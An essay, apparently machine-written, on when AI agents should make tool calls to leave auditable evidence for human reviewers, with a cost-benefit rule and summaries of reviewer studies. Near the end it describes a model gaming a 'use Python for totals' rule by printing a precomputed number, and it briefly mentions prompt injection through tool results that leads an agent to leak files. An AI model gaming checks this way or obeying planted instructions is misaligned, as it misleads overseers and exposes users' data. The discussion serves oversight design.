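A developer can train a model to multiply unaided and still require it to use Python when it prepares a company's accounts. The skill remains useful because a model that can estimate the answer is more likely to notice a faulty tool. Similarly, people who had saved a word list without memorising it rarely noticed when a word had been added.

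Wang and colleagues also warn that an agent obscures the logic of its decisions when it reasons at length and constantly calls tools. A cluttered trace does make that logic harder to follow, but doing the same work in the model's activations hides it completely.

In one theory of tool use, a task demands a certain amount of effort, which the agent can divide between its own reasoning and its tools. The theory doesn't cover whether anyone else can check the agent's work, or how much effort that takes. Checking usually takes less effort when the agent has left code to rerun.

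### The case for leaving evidence

Nian and colleagues argue that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. On this view, a tool call can be worthwhile even when the model would have been right without it, because a reviewer doesn't know in advance which answers are right.

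Wang and colleagues' definition allows such calls. If the task is to supply a total together with an independent calculation that a reviewer can rerun, internal reasoning alone can't complete it, so the call is necessary. The disagreement is then about which tasks should include evidence, which depends largely on how much harm an unnoticed error would do.

### Adding an audit term to the rule

The decision rule can include this benefit as an extra term:

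```
gain in accuracy × value of a right answer
+ loss from an undetected error × fall in the chance of one
>  extra cost of the call
```

The chance of an undetected error is the chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by the chance that reviewers miss the mistake. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time with or without the tool, a right answer is worth 1, and an undetected error subtracts 4. Suppose also that reviewers catch 10% of errors in bare answers and 60% of errors in recorded computations.

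| | Bare answer | Recorded computation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of an error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that reviewers miss it | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Chance of an undetected error | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Expected loss | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The call lowers the expected loss by 0.10, so it is worth making if the penalty for making it is less than that. Without the audit term, it would not be worth making at any penalty above zero.

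The loss of 4 should cover only the harm from the error going unnoticed, since the first line of the rule already includes the value of a right answer. The example also assumes that correcting a detected error involves no loss. If each correction involves a loss of 1, the benefit of the call falls from 0.10 to 0.075.

The audit term adds less value when the model is more accurate. At 99% accuracy with the same detection rates, the call is worth only 0.02. But people may trust a better model with more important work, and if an undetected error causes a loss of 20 instead of 4, the benefit is back to 0.10.

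The benefit also depends on somebody reading the record. If reviewers look at only one answer in ten, the benefit drops from 0.10 to 0.01. An unread record may still be useful later if someone disputes the answer or an investigator has to reconstruct what happened.

The record of a tool call can be useful even if the model's answer didn't depend on the tool. If the model called Python only after working out the answer, a reviewer still has an independent calculation that supports the number. That may be enough to judge whether the answer is right, but not to judge the model's motives or how it would handle the next problem.

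### How much better reviewers do with a record

The 10% and 60% detection rates are only illustrative. To measure the real rates, researchers would have to show reviewers the same errors with and without the recorded computation and ask them to accept or reject each answer.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, came close to this. They showed 90 people ten statements about how visitors used a shopping website, four of which were wrong. Some of the wrong statements misreported a correct result, and others came from an analysis that had left out a filter, much as the revenue agent left out refunds. One group saw only the statements, another also saw code and its output, and a third saw each step of the analysis in a visual panel. People rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate):

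| Average rating | Statement only | Code and output | Steps and results |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong statements | +1.63 | +0.03 | −2.17 |
| Correct statements | +1.11 | +2.40 | +2.79 |

Without an explanation, people trusted the wrong statements at least as much as the correct ones. Code made people more sceptical of the wrong statements and more confident in the correct ones, although 16 of the 30 people in that group were beginners at coding or had never coded. The panel worked much better, but it also marked the errors in red, so its result reflects both the record and an explicit warning. These are average ratings, so they do not show how many errors people would have caught.

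Written reasoning seems to help less. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people answers to hard science and maths problems that most of them could not solve. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer and 54.0% when they also saw the model's reasoning. In the worked example, that improvement of 0.2 percentage points would be worth 0.0004. Seeing the reasoning also raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%. The audit term leaves out this benefit, which can matter when most answers are right and each false alarm wastes time.

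The two studies used different people and problems, so they do not prove that code is better evidence than reasoning. That is still plausible, because code and its output give a reviewer something definite to compare with the claim.

How a harness displays the record matters too. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a clearer display raised people's accuracy on questions about a coding agent's runs from 76% to 95% and cut the time per question from about 100 seconds to 44. But the multiple-choice questions told people what to look for, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown error.

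*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested business users on a flawed analysis in which an AI system had to find the best price in a range but tried only one price. Eight of nine people noticed the flaw when the answer laid out the steps, compared with five of ten who saw an ordinary answer in an earlier study. When the display also listed alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. People still found more technical alternatives hard to evaluate.

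A recorded computation can also draw reviewers' attention away from steps that are more likely to be wrong. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge an agent's work, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A reviewer who only reruns the arithmetic learns little if that is the part most likely to be right.

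### What the extra calls cost

The cost of a call includes fees and delay, but also the time people spend reviewing it. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test whether companies can rely on an agent, gives a simple formula:

```
cost per case = cost of running the agent + cost of a review × share of cases reviewed
```

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison that used this approach. The two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. But to reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

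*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow just because agents produce more work. If too many routine calls make reviewers hurry and their detection rate drops from 60% to 40%, the benefit of each call in the example falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The drop affects every record they read, including the important ones.

Reliable agents can have the same effect. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said they stopped checking an AI system once it seemed to be doing a good job. The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed defects that made a test fail, but they often missed defects the tests didn't catch, even when they felt highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem.

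*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that giving a reviewing model the agent's full trace did not consistently improve results on three benchmarks, and raised the cost of the review by 29% to 43% on two of them. The paper recommends showing the reviewer the task and the agent's changes by default. That default makes sense when the reviewer can run the finished program, but it would be less useful for checking a revenue total whose source data has since changed.

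Extra calls can also expose private information. If an agent sends a patient's weight and diagnosis to an outside service to calculate a dose, it discloses both and leaves another copy in the log. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on what evidence a system should collect and keep. Running the calculation on the hospital's own computers avoids the disclosure, but the log still holds the extra copy.

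A call made only for evidence should not change anything. Looking up an existing flight booking is safe, but repeating the booking request to get a record could buy a second ticket.

Finally, an attacker can plant instructions in the material that a tool returns, such as a line on a web page telling the agent to send its files elsewhere. Most of the problems found in the security scan that Nian and colleagues cite involved tools that accepted input from the model without checking it, which could let a manipulated model leak data or run harmful commands. The scan counted weaknesses in the code, so it does not show how often attacks succeed. But even rare attacks could outweigh the benefit of a record. If a search carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak with a harm of 100, the expected harm would cancel the 0.10 gained in the example. A local program that multiplies two numbers carries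 almost none of this risk.

### Which kinds of work gain most

Calls made for others to check are most useful in arithmetic and data analysis, because a reviewer can rerun the code and find errors in the method, as in the revenue audit. These calls also take little compute and usually have no side effects.

Search provides provenance, a record of where a claim came from, but it is harder to repeat. The record is most useful when it concerns the exact claim or action it is meant to support. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that, before refunding a customer's charge, needs evidence that this charge is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. Looking up a different charge for the same amount does not support the refund, even if the refund turns out to be correct. Looking up the right charge would show that the agent had enough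 evidence, though not that the model relied on it.

Judgement and planning gain little from such calls, because the model still makes the decisive step itself. Suppose an agent has to choose a supplier. It gives one company 8 out of 10 for price, 6 for speed and 9 for quality, weights these at 50%, 30% and 20%, and has Python calculate a total of 7.6. It helps somewhat that the reviewer can now see the scores and weights. But Python has confirmed only the sum, and the reviewer still has to judge whether the company deserved those scores.

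Asking another model for the scores would not solve this. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) warns that when developers wrap a model's opinion in a tool, the agent gives it as much weight as a database result. The trace then appears to contain independent evidence but has only a second judgement. For this kind of work, the agent's reasons and the facts behind them would probably help a reviewer more than an extra call.

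### Requiring calls or leaving the choice to the model

A developer could let the model decide when a record is worthwhile, but the model usually lacks the information it needs, such as how many errors the reviewers catch and possibly how much harm an error would do. It may also have learned to avoid calls if its training penalised them. When a call is missing, a reviewer can't tell whether the model judged it unnecessary or failed to consider it.

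A rule for named computations avoids these problems. For example, a company could require every total in a financial report to match the output of a recorded calculation. The harness can check this automatically and send the report back if a calculation is missing.

*EPISTEME* (2026) describes a harness that enforces a similar rule for coding agents. Before a command runs, the model must state what type of action it is and why it is needed. If the statement is badly formed, the harness rejects it. Otherwise the harness runs the command, compares the files before and after, and records any conflict between the statement and what happened. The reason is still only the model's own account, but a reviewer can check it against the observed changes.

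A model told to use Python for every total can follow that rule without providing any evidence for its answer. It could work out the total internally and run `print(44968332)`. The output would match the answer, but Python would have calculated nothing. The rule therefore has to require code that starts from the source data, and someone has to check that the code does. A rule also doesn't cover computations its author didn't think to name, and it can lower accuracy if the model is bad at using the tool.

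It is probably best to require calls for a short list of computations and leave the rest to the model. The audit term can help decide what belongs on the list. With the accuracy and detection rates in the example, a call with an overhead of 0.02 is worth making once the harm from an undetected error exceeds 0.8 times the value of a right answer. An error in a company's accounts would easily exceed that threshold, but an error in a rough estimate for a private note probably would not.
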